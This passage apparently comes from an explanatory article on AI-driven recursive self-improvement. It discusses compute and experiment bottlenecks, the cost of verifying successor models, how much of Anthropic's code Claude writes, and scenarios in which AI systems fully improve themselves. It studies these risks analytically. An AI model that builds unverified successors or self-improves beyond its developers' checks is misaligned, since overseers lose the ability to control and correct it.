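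So an explosion looks possible on the first estimate, but on the second a shortage of computing power would probably prevent it. The data are too weak to decide between the two, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

Ord also considers what could end rapid growth. Progress might stop at the limits of the available training data, of silicon chips or of neural networks, well before reaching any limit on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI takes over research from people, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation times can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

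In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulates how experiments limit the pace of discovery. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but its tests take just as long. If one agent identifies the best choice 90% of the time, another does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise guess, the first can be at most nine times as fast. Even an agent that always made the best choice needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical domain but only 9.4 in a digital one, mostly because the physical tests took 100 times as long.

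The ninefold limit follows from treating intelligence as the ability to choose well among given hypotheses. A more intelligent agent might also invent a quicker test or learn more from each result.

In these models, time spent on verification could count as part of the generation time. An agent that wanted to keep its total risk low over a long chain would have to test each successor more thoroughly than the last, so generation times might grow instead of shrinking. A developer that skipped the tests could move faster, so a requirement to verify successors would slow an explosion only if all the leading developers followed it.

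### How much AI research AI already does

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Anthropic says the remaining bottleneck is choosing which problems to work on.

AI can write most of the code without speeding up research by the same proportion. If coding took 40% of a project's time and AI reduced this to nothing, the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain. Single discoveries can also have small effects. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose algorithmic discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. It would take 69 cuts of that size to halve the training time.

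Better checking would remove only part of the bottleneck in choosing problems. If a researcher can test whether a proposed direction works, an AI can learn from the results. But someone first has to decide which directions are worth testing, and Chen and colleagues point out that more reliable tests don't show which ones are.

More capable agents also aren't necessarily better at making further improvements, as Liu and colleagues emphasise. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced better and better coding agents while its procedure for selecting and testing them stayed the same. An explosion of the kind Good described also requires agents to get better at making improvements.

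Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark see three possible futures, according to *Anthropic suggests slowing AI research until we can align it* (2026). AI capabilities may level off, AI may keep making work more efficient but expose bottlenecks elsewhere, or AI systems may become able to improve themselves fully. Alexander's theorem doesn't show which to expect. It doesn't rule out even the third, as long as developers and their AI systems keep building successors without knowing that everything those successors believe is true.
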